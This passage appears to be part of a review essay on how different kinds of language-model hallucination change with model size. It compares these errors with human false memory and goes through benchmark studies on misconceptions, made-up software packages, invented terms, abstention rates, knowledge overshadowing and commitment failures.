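The lure therefore passes whenever *δ* is smaller than *m*. The proof is sound, but 10 of the 24 lures did not pass in the experiment. For those lists, some studied words must have fallen below the threshold or passed it by less than *δ*. So a system of this kind can avoid some false alarms if it also misses some studied words, as a cautious person can.

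Ray Barman and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't apply to a system that also keeps the exact words and checks them. They use this to explain why Qwen2.5 had a false-alarm rate of zero when they asked it directly whether each lure was on the list. They argue that the lures are still indistinguishable from the studied words inside the model, and that checking the list overrides this. But the model computes its answer from its internal numbers, so at least some of those numbers must differ between lures and studied words.

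Similarity between embeddings can show how closely *sleep* is related to a list, which helps researchers choose lures or predict which lists will mislead people. It can't show by itself that a system remembers anything, because *sleep* and *bed* are just as similar before the list is presented as after. To test memory with similarity, a researcher has to add a record of the presented words and a rule for accepting a test word, and the false-alarm rate depends heavily on that rule.

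### Recalling without the list

A closer comparison with people would test what a model has stored in its parameters, without a list to consult. *The Price of Meaning* reports a false-alarm rate of zero on a test of "parametric memory", but the researchers put the list in the prompt there too, so the test measured reading the list rather than recalling it from parameters.

The same researchers did test recall from parameters with 14,267 factual questions. Qwen2.5 answered every question correctly when fewer than 50 sentences in a sample from Wikipedia were similar to the question, but only 11% when more than 1,000 were. A perfect score is surprisingly high for a model of that size, so the first group may have contained very few questions. The researchers measured accuracy rather than the kinds of error, so the drop doesn't show that the wrong answers were related to the right ones.

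Researchers could run a proper DRM experiment on parametric knowledge by training models of several sizes on the same new word lists, then asking which words were on them without including the lists in the prompt. They would need to compare the models at similar hit rates for studied words. Otherwise, a larger model might make fewer false alarms only because it had memorised the lists more thoroughly, the same problem that arises when the lists are in the prompt.

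Even then, the word *sleep* would have appeared many times in the model's earlier training, and the model would have to determine whether the word had also appeared in the experiment. Johnson and colleagues found that sports fans have the same difficulty with the logos of teams they know well. Factual questions avoid this problem because the model only has to give the right answer, not identify its source.

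## Which errors become rarer as language models grow?

Larger language models usually make fewer factual errors, but some kinds of error become rarer much faster than others. Models improve most slowly at rejecting false names that look ordinary, such as the name of a software package that nobody published. In some model families, the largest model does worse at this than a smaller one.

### Common misconceptions

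The best-known evidence that larger models make more errors comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a superstition or popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The largest, with 175 billion, replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

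Lin and colleagues tested four model families and found that the largest models in each were generally the least truthful. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. They expected this, because a model that gets better at predicting what people write should also get better at repeating their common mistakes.

The scoring favored small models because it counted any answer without a false statement as truthful, including "No comment" and the irrelevant remark about glass. Larger models gave more informative answers. But they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models couldn't avoid the question. No model did significantly better than random guessing on that version.

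The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because the researchers threw out many questions it consistently answered correctly. But that can't be the whole explanation. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) points out that the same trend appeared in the GPT-2, GPT-J and T5 families, which the researchers hadn't used to select questions.

On these questions, larger models made plausible errors more often, as a strict parallel with developmental reversal requires. But the cause was different. The large model had read the claim about bad luck many times, whereas nobody had told Roediger and McDermott's students that *sleep* was on the list.

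Lin and colleagues thought that changing how developers train models would help more than making them larger. Newer models soon did better on the test, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow requests, and WebGPT, which could search the web. They still scored well below the human participant, who gave true answers 94% of the time. A model that has read about a superstition has presumably also read that it is false, so further training can teach it to present the correction as fact instead of the superstition.

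### Impossible programming requests

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) compared several kinds of error in 17 models with between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 270 programming requests that contained a trap and 91 similar requests that a programmer could carry out as written, and gave all of them to each model.

Some of the requests were for code known to be mathematically impossible, such as a program that counts exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data using a fixed amount of memory. Others involved plausible-sounding software that doesn't exist, such as *express-fastrouter*, supposedly a package for building websites. The rest included misspelled names of real packages and classic problems with a small change that makes the textbook answer wrong.

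Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. The 17 models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the 270 requests and refused 31%. The other 15% were sound answers, such as code that used the correct spelling of a package. General caution doesn't explain the refusals, because the models refused only one of 1,547 requests that they could have met.

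| Share of requests that led to made-up code | Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 14–32 billion (8 models) | 80 billion or more (5 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible nonexistent software | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Misspelled names and other requests | 34% | 10% | 13% |
| All 270 requests | 77% | 51% | 40% |

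Errors on theoretical impossibilities fell by more than 60% from the smallest models to the largest, while errors on plausible nonexistent software fell by about 30%. Errors fell even more slowly for packages in the Rust programming language and in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, accepted all 22 invented npm and Rust names.

Errors on plausible nonexistent software become rarer as models grow, but they fall more slowly than other errors, so they make up a larger share of the total. There were 118 theoretical requests, and the published rates imply about 106 requests for plausible nonexistent software. An average small model therefore made about 93 errors on the nonexistent software, and an average large model made about 65. These were about 45% of all errors for small models and about 60% for large ones.

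Both main groups consist of related errors, because even code for an impossible algorithm is on topic. The groups differ in how a model could detect the problem. Well-known theorems rule out the impossible algorithm, but a model can't use a theorem to check whether anyone has published a package called *express-fastrouter*. To reject that name, it must have learned the real packages well enough to treat an unfamiliar name as a warning, much as a person might reject a false memory by reasoning that they would remember such an event.

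The models accepted a misspelled package name on only 14% of requests, compared with 94% for the nonexistent npm packages. A misspelling closely resembles one well-known name, so the model can correct it. Part of the gap may come from the programming language, since the models accepted nonexistent Python packages only 63% of the time.

In these tests the user supplies the false name, which makes them more like a suggestive interview than a DRM list. The rates in the table would probably be different with other wording. Models made up code for 64% of requests worded as routine work on internal documents, but for 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language.

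### Is size responsible for the improvement?

Some of the improvement in Dasu and colleagues' experiment may come from better training rather than size, because all four of the smallest models came out in 2023 or 2024 and all five of the largest in 2025 or 2026. The researchers also ran the models with up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form that may have made them less accurate.

Training makes a large difference. Among models with 30 to 32 billion parameters, the overall error rate ranged from 29% for Google's Gemma 4 to 68% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, a wider gap than the one between the average error rates of the smallest and largest groups.

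Comparing models within a family removes some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss comes in two sizes, with 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, and both had an overall error rate of 46%. The larger model erred slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on plausible software (80% against 79%). However, the smaller model uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and the larger uses 5.1 billion, so they are closer in size by that measure.

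The result was different for another pair of models, both from 2024 and both run in compressed form. The 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder made errors on 69% of requests, and the 32-billion-parameter version on 37%. Greater size therefore seems to help in some model families, but two pairs are too few to say how often.

Only MiniMax-M3, which has 428 billion parameters, did much better on plausible software. It made up code for 31% of those requests and for half of the npm and Rust ones. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and on 28 of the 361 requests it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens before answering. It could have met eight of those 28 requests. With a limit eight times as high, it finished 23 of the 28.

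Long reasoning may have helped MiniMax-M3, but it isn't enough by itself to keep the error rate low. The version of DeepSeek-R1 with the 68% error rate is also a reasoning model, and so is MiniMax-M2.7, which had an error rate of 51%.

### Terms and events that don't exist

Outside programming, larger models sometimes make more errors. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a text collection of more than two trillion tokens. In some questions, they asked models whether the thing existed. In others, they assumed that it did and asked what it was, when it began or where it happened. They counted any answer other than an abstention as an error.

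They tested several sizes of two model families on about 2,000 of the inventions. The table averages their results for terms and names.

| Model | Errors when asked whether it exists | Errors when the question assumes it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 6% | 16% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 6% | 22% |
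| Llama 3, 8 billion | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 9% | 26% |

Qwen3 improves up to 14 billion parameters, then gets almost as bad as the smallest version. The larger Llama 3 makes more than three times as many errors as the smaller one when the question assumes the thing exists.

The larger Llama is no worse when someone asks it directly, though, which suggests that it can recognise an invention about as well as the smaller model but is more likely to go along with the question. Jung and Gonen also found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts, including the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen3, tended to abstain more on common real ones. Their low error rates may be partly due to a general tendency to abstain. The researchers didn't run that check on the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models, so it isn't clear how much of the rise in errors comes from a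 drop in that tendency. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported a similar shift from abstentions to wrong answers in older model families.

Researchers could test for a loss of caution by comparing how models respond to invented concepts that closely resemble real ones and to invented concepts that resemble none, much as psychologists compared lures with unrelated words.

### Errors later in long answers

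Most tests of factual errors use short questions. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied longer answers from 11 models in three families, using another model to check each factual claim. False claims became more common towards the end of an answer, and the relative increase was generally greater in larger models. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable.

The absolute rates suggest otherwise. The table covers Qwen3's answers to LongFact++, a set of questions on 401 topics. The original results don't include the error rate at the end, so it is calculated here from the starting rate and the relative increase. It is approximate because those two figures come from different statistical models.

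| Qwen3 size | Claims false at the start | Relative increase | Claims false at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | about 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | about 57% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | about 49% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | about 42% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | about 34% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | about 28% |

The largest model makes fewer errors than the smallest throughout the answer. Its error rate more than doubles as the answer goes on, but only because it starts so low. Error rates rise by about 9 percentage points for the smallest model, 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 for the largest.

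Small models also have less room to get worse. An error rate of 63% can rise by at most 59% before every claim is false, whereas a rate of 11% could rise ninefold. Using odds, the number of false claims for each true one, reduces this problem because odds have no upper limit. Chakrabarti's figures imply that the odds of a false claim multiply by about 1.5 over the course of an answer for the smallest Qwen3, 2.7 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 3.1 for the largest. So the limit on error rates doesn't explain the whole trend, but most of the increase occurs between the smallest model and the 4-billion-parameter one.

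The trend is also less consistent on other questions. When the models wrote biographies, the odds rose most steeply for the smallest Llama model, and more steeply for the smaller OLMo model than for the larger one.

The results are less favourable to large models on WildHallucinations, whose questions cover things that people have mentioned in real conversations with chatbots. By the same calculation, the error rate rises by the end of the answer from 89% to about 92% for the smallest Qwen3 and from 45% to about 85% for the largest, so most of the larger model's advantage disappears. This test covered only 48 topics, so the exact figures are uncertain.

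Chakrabarti thinks errors build up because a model treats its own false claims as part of the text it has to continue. In answers that contained both true and false claims, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 followed a true claim with a false one 29% of the time, and a false claim with another false one 50% of the time. The figures for the smallest model were 74% and 80%. A false claim therefore raises the chance of another by more in the larger model, but that chance is still lower than in the smallest model.

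To look for the cause, Chakrabarti compared each model with a larger one, which served as a reference. For each possible next token, δ is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two models give it. The average of δ² then splits into two parts:

Average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The average of δ measures how far the smaller model is from the reference overall, and the variance measures how much that gap differs between tokens. Both parts shrank as models grew from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, but the part from the average shrank faster, so the variance's share of the total rose from 31% to 49%. Errors on nonexistent software similarly became less common while making up a larger share of all errors.

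Chakrabarti also changed the models' probabilities while they were writing, to reduce the variance without changing the average. This cut later false claims by 35% to 74% in six models, which is fairly good evidence that the variance contributes to them. However, the method requires running the larger model at the same time, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, so a practical version would probably prevent fewer false claims.

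The paper also tests semantic entropy, a way to detect false claims by asking a model the same question many times. A claim is more likely to be false if the answers disagree about it. In four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, disagreement was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer. A checker using this method would therefore be more likely to miss these later errors.

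Disagreement about false claims was also lower in the larger models. This doesn't mean their errors are harder to detect, because detectors rely on the difference between false and true claims, and the published scores cover only false ones. The number of false claims in the comparison also fell, from 5,351 for the smallest model to 2,098 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in the latest models

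Companies rarely publish the sizes of the most capable models, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' progress comes from size. But some benchmarks at least separate wrong answers from abstentions. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, without outside help, and told them to answer only if they were confident.

Their "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It isn't the share of answers that are wrong. It covers only the questions that a model failed to get right, and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of an abstention or a partly correct answer:

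Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

For example, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right in November 2025 and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of all questions. The table shows other published scores converted in the same way. The 2026 scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised version of the test.

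| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The best models now know much more than those of a year ago and give fewer wrong answers. The revised test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the table shows. On the original questions, the best score for right answers minus wrong ones rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 33 by about April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, and then to 44 by about September.

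Knowing more doesn't make a model better at declining questions it can't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Of the questions it doesn't get right, it answers about 69% incorrectly, compared with 11% for Gemini. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor to Fable 5.1, ranked first for accuracy on this test but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one.

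A small model can also have a very low hallucination rate. In about September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' test, at 1%. A model that small can't know much, and it presumably abstained on nearly everything it didn't know.

Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to get more questions right but don't reliably have lower hallucination rates. Larger models can still make fewer errors, because the hallucination rate is measured only over the questions a model doesn't get right. If that rate stays at 50% while the share of right answers rises from 20% to 40%, the share of wrong answers falls from 40% to 30%.

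How often a model abstains seems to depend heavily on training. *Know2Guess* (2026) included questions that models should answer and questions on which they should abstain. Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, abstained on all the questions where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Llama 3, also with 8 billion, abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion, abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and only 6% of those it should have answered.

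The balance can also shift between versions of one model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains on factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

Recent models make fewer errors overall on these benchmarks. But the benchmarks don't sort wrong answers by how closely they relate to the right one, so the results don't show whether plausible errors have fallen as fast as unrelated ones.

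They also leave out web search, which many people's chatbots now use. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps chatbots reject invented concepts, probably because it finds no matches. But they say it may help less with rare terms that return a few results, or in languages with less material online. They add that some hospitals and security agencies can't let a model search the web.

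## Do learned associations cause plausible hallucinations?

Learned associations cause some hallucinations. A model that has learned a fact can still answer wrongly because a stronger association interferes. Errors that draw on associations with the subject are also unusually hard to tell from correct answers. It is much less certain that such errors become more common as models grow, because the relevant experiments either didn't compare models of different sizes or measured something other than the number of these errors.

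### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of error called knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares its wording. In one example, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea answers "Kim Jong Un". The association between that name and North Korea is so strong that the word "singer" hardly affects the answer.

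The result looks like a gist-based false memory because the answer fits the general topic but not the details, but the proposed cause is different. Overshadowing depends on shared wording and on how often each fact appears in training, whereas *sleep* fits the bedtime list because of what the words mean.

A simple pair of phrases shows how Zhang and colleagues measure the effect. "Happy New" should lead to "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" should lead to "Day". If the training text contains the first phrase far more often, a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The measure uses two probabilities:

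- **RR**, the recall rate, is the probability that the model gives the common answer where it is right ("Year" after "Happy New").
- **HR**, the hallucination rate, is the probability that the model gives the same answer where it is wrong ("Year" after "Happy Groundhog").

Dividing one by the other gives the relative hallucination rate:

R = HR ÷ RR

R is 0 if the model never outputs "Year" after "Groundhog", and 1 if it is just as likely to output "Year" after "Groundhog" as after "New".

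To control exactly what the models learned, Zhang and colleagues trained them from scratch on sequences of random tokens arranged in pairs like this one. None of the training sequences was wrong, so false training data couldn't explain the errors. R increased when the common sequences outnumbered the rare ones by more, and when the shared wording was longer compared with the part that differed. It also increased with model size, according to this formula:

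R(S) = γ log(S ÷ S_c)

Here S is the number of parameters, and γ and S_c are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. γ sets how steeply R rises with S, and S_c is the size at which the formula gives an R of zero. Each doubling of S adds γ log 2 to R.

The model often still stores the rarer fact. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that hides each word of a question in turn to find one that the model is giving too little weight, and then favours answers that depend on that word. In a test on invented events and their dates, this raised the accuracy of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) from 41% to 65%. The method adds no information, so the model must have already stored something about many of the dates it had been getting wrong.

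Such errors also occur in models with ordinary training. OLMo, a model with a public training corpus, included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men, in a list of outstanding female AI scientists. GPT-4o correctly said that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive when the box was opened, but answered 50% when the question described the box at greater length. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are.

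### Does overshadowing grow with model size?

R is a ratio, so it can rise with model size because HR goes up or because RR goes down. A higher R therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models make more overshadowing errors. The numbers below are invented.

| | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer where it is right (RR) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Common answer where it is wrong (HR) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
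| R | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both large models have an R of 0.60, but model A makes more of these errors than the small model and model B makes fewer. Model B's R is high because it has learned the common fact badly. Model A is probably closer to what happened, since the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving. A model that has learned the common facts almost perfectly has an RR near 1, so its R is almost the same as its HR.

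Even with a real rise in HR, the larger model could be more accurate. After "Happy Groundhog", the small model might produce "Day" 20% of the time, "Year" 36% and something unrelated 44%. Model A might produce "Day" 40% of the time, "Year" 54% and something unrelated 6%. Total errors would fall from 80% to 60% while plausible errors increased, which is the pattern required for a parallel with developmental reversal. R can't show whether this pattern occurs, because it leaves out both the right answers and the unrelated errors.

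The evidence is also weakest for the link with model size. Zhang and colleagues used five Pythia models, with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For larger sizes, they used models with other designs, including GPT-J, Mistral and Llama. When they trained existing models further, they updated the Pythia models after every 16 examples, but updated GPT-J, Mistral and the 7-billion-parameter Llama after every example, so those larger models received 16 times as many updates over the same number of passes through the data. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from differences in design or training.

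The formulas from the random sequences predicted the error rates in those experiments impressively well, with an average relative error of 8%. The experiments used ordinary English sentences, but the facts were still artificial. In one set, the model learned that five unrelated events took place in Dubai and that a sixth took place in Istanbul. If the model then answers "Dubai" for the sixth, it is repeating the most common answer, which has no real connection with the event.

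Zhang and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which Dasu and colleagues tested on nonexistent software, has 671 billion. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is almost as wide as the whole range of sizes Zhang and colleagues covered. The formula also can't hold at every size, because HR can't exceed 1, so R has to level off if the model knows the common facts well. The paper gives the size of the training data as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another, but both are far below the trillions that a modern model learns from.

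Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and so merge rare facts into common ones. However, their mathematical argument has no term for model size, only for how often the facts appear and how much wording they share. Their experiments are good evidence that overshadowing happens, but don't show whether it gets worse in the large models that people use.

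### Errors that draw on knowledge of the subject

Cheang and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database, to ask 12,293 questions about real people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They sorted the wrong answers into associated and unassociated errors according to how much the model's predictions changed when they blocked its attention to the person's name.

Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral, with 7 billion, gave 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. Only about one error in six was associated for Llama 3, and one in seven for Mistral. The proportions of the three kinds of answer depended heavily on how well known the person was, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia page. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

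| | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |
| Associated errors as a share of all errors | 1% | 29% |

For popular people, Llama 3 made about half as many errors in total but 14 times as many associated ones. This is the closest match to developmental reversal in any of these experiments, because right answers and plausible errors both increase with knowledge.

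But the comparison is between people one model has learned a lot about and people it has learned little about, not between a large model and a small one. Cheang and colleagues tested only two models, which were almost the same size and came from different companies. If a larger model had learned as much about obscure people as Llama 3 has about famous ones, it might make more associated errors about the obscure people. It would also have learned more about the famous people and might make fewer errors of both kinds about them, so the total could rise or fall.

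The test also measures how much an answer depends on the person's name, which isn't quite the same as how closely the answer is related to the person. A model that knows nothing about someone can still guess their father's surname from their own. For dates of birth, it's hard to say what a related wrong answer would be. So some of the associated errors may not be plausible in the way that "Chicago" is for Obama's birthplace.

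### Hard to detect and hard to refuse

Cheang and colleagues tested whether several signals could separate errors from correct answers. Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. These are the scores for Llama 3.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
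|---|---|---|
| Internal state where the answer forms | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Internal state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal worked badly on associated errors and well on unassociated ones. Checking whether repeated answers to the same question agreed gave a similar result, with scores of 0.62 and 0.84.

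Part of this gap follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated if it resembled a correct answer on one internal measure, so a detector based on attention was bound to do poorly on those errors. The sorting explains less directly why the answer's probability scored low, because the researchers didn't use probability to sort the errors. The model assigned about as much probability to its associated errors as to its correct answers.

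The researchers also trained models to decline questions the models had got wrong. The training data contained 1,000 of these questions, with a refusal as the new answer, and 1,000 questions the model had got right, with the answer unchanged. After training on unassociated errors, Llama 3 refused 82% of new questions of the same kind, compared with only 33% after training on associated errors.

The model that learned from unassociated errors also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse the first kind than the second. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the model's internal state mostly reflects whether it is recalling something about the subject rather than whether the answer is true.

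### Are wrong answers just more famous?

If associations cause errors, models might simply prefer names they have seen often. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested this by asking six models about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an answer's popularity by how many languages have a Wikipedia page about it. They also counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both the answer and the subject of the question.

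About 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the topic, were more popular than the right answer. Between 20% and 40% appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did, as when the model names a film's producer instead of its director.

The first range is less striking than it looks, because roughly half of wrong answers picked at random would be more popular than the right one. The median wrong director had pages in five languages, compared with 21 for the right director. The preference for popular answers is clear only for basketball players' birthplaces, where the median wrong city had pages in 186 languages and the right one in 75. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the same few cities. But naming a big city for an unfamiliar player is a blind guess, like "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, so these popular answers are mostly unrelated errors.

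A link between the wrong answer and the subject is better evidence that an error is plausible. The median wrong director appeared alongside the film in two Wikipedia documents, which a director picked at random would rarely do. For films and songs, ChatGPT was also more confident in wrong answers that appeared with the subject more often (correlations of 0.50 and 0.66), but for basketball players the correlation was only 0.04.

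Ni and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion, 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. For wrong answers about films, the correlation between the model's confidence in an answer and the answer's co-occurrence with the subject was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23, in order of model size. For songs, it was 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24. The correlation was no weaker in the larger models, but it didn't clearly grow with size. These figures don't show how many such errors each model made.

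Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about fame. They wrote 2,925 questions that each described a scientist and named two similar candidates, with one fact that ruled out the wrong candidate. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for a version of Gemini to 37% for a version of DeepSeek.

The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but all eight combinations of model and setting had lower error rates on those questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its lower reasoning setting had an error rate of 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% when it was not.

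The two results conflict less than they appear to. When a model has to produce a name, it may produce a popular one more easily. Hu and colleagues supplied both names, which removes that advantage. A model has also learned more about a famous scientist, which makes it easier to detect that a fact rules that person out. And the errors about film directors weren't skewed toward famous people.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from associations between a particular scientist and, for example, an award or an institution. That would fit the finding that wrong answers are often linked to the subject, but the researchers didn't measure those associations directly.

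A model can have the relevant facts and still fail to use them when it compares two similar people, so ignorance is not the only cause of these errors. In 61% of the cases it got wrong, the same Claude model correctly answered separate questions about both candidates. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations made no errors. But each question offered only two similar scientists, so nearly every error was bound to be plausible, and the error rates can't show how common plausible errors are elsewhere.

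### Wrong answers with the right one available

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to give the right answer at the moment it gave a wrong one. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one case, where the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, "Saint", "St" and other valid openings had a combined probability of about 0.5. But the most likely single token was "Mos", at 0.31, so the model wrote something else.

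They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total is at least 0.2. They asked each model 3,000 short factual questions. The table shows the results for instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests.

| Model and parameters | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers | Commitment failures with a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 2,751 | 453 | 16% | 81 |
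| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 2,262 | 589 | 26% | 128 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 2,117 | 667 | 32% | 128 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1,908 | 777 | 41% | 114 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 84 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2,054 | 577 | 28% | 157 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | 178 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 170 |

As models get larger, commitment failures rise from 16% to 47% of errors. Their number rises too, even though larger models make fewer errors overall. If commitment failures were all plausible errors, this would be the increase required for a strict parallel with developmental reversal.

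However, in about 80% of these cases the model's first token was a valid start to the right answer. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the high probability of "Adam" may have come from Levine, so the measure doesn't show whether Smith was ever a likely answer. Adam Levine also isn't a plausible error for Adam Smith, since the two men share little except a first name.

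The last column leaves these cases out. The remaining failures increase from the smallest models to the mid-sized ones and then level off or fall slightly. They are better evidence that the right answer was available, but each model has only 81 to 178 of them.

Some of the other cases may not be errors. Yeom and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it didn't contain any accepted form of the right one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an answer can fail to match a list of accepted answers because the list is missing a valid one. If the list had only "Elizabeth II of the United Kingdom", for example, a model that wrote "Elizabeth II" would be marked wrong despite identifying the right person with near certainty. Larger models can give more right answers, so they would probably have more right answers marked wrong this way.

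Better knowledge could also raise the share of errors that are commitment failures without making any answer worse. Suppose a small model gets 10 of 100 questions right, gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 on another 15, and gives it almost no probability on the other 75. Its commitment failures are 15 of its 90 errors, or 17%. A larger model gets 45 right, reaches the 0.2 threshold on another 25, and gives the right answer almost no probability on the other 30. Its commitment failures are 25 of its 55 errors, or 45%. Both the number and the share have risen, yet the right answer may have become more probable on every question, though on some not by enough for the model to choose it. An even larger model could get most of those 25 questions right.

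In Yeom and colleagues' results for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the model mostly just gave the right answer less probability when it failed, although they argue that the difference lies in how it spread its probability across different forms of that answer. The most likely form had an average probability of 0.26 in failures with a wrong first token and 0.78 in correct answers. When they added up all the forms, the averages were still about 0.26 and 0.79. Combining the forms before choosing fixed only about 2% of these failures in the two largest instruction-tuned models, which suggests that cases like Saint Basil's Cathedral are rare.

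### Confidence after further training

The clearest effect in Yeom and colleagues' results is that larger models were more confident in the wrong token. Among failures with a wrong first token, the average probability of that token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama.

Base models, which have learned only to predict text, didn't follow this pattern. The average was 0.26 in the smallest Llama base model and 0.33 in the 70-billion-parameter one. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen base model it was 0.31. (The mid-sized Qwen base models are little use here, because they tended to begin with blank lines instead of an answer.)

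Size alone therefore doesn't make a model much more confident in its errors. Most of the increase seems to come from the further training, which made little difference in the smallest models and a large one in the biggest. Larger models may respond more strongly to this training, or companies may train their larger models more extensively.

But the share of errors that are commitment failures also rose in Llama base models, from 18% with 1 billion parameters to 40% with 70 billion. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the share was almost the same for the base model (42%) and the instruction-tuned one (41%). These results support the idea that the share rises mainly because larger models know more, while confidence in the wrong answer comes from post-training.

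### Rewards for guessing

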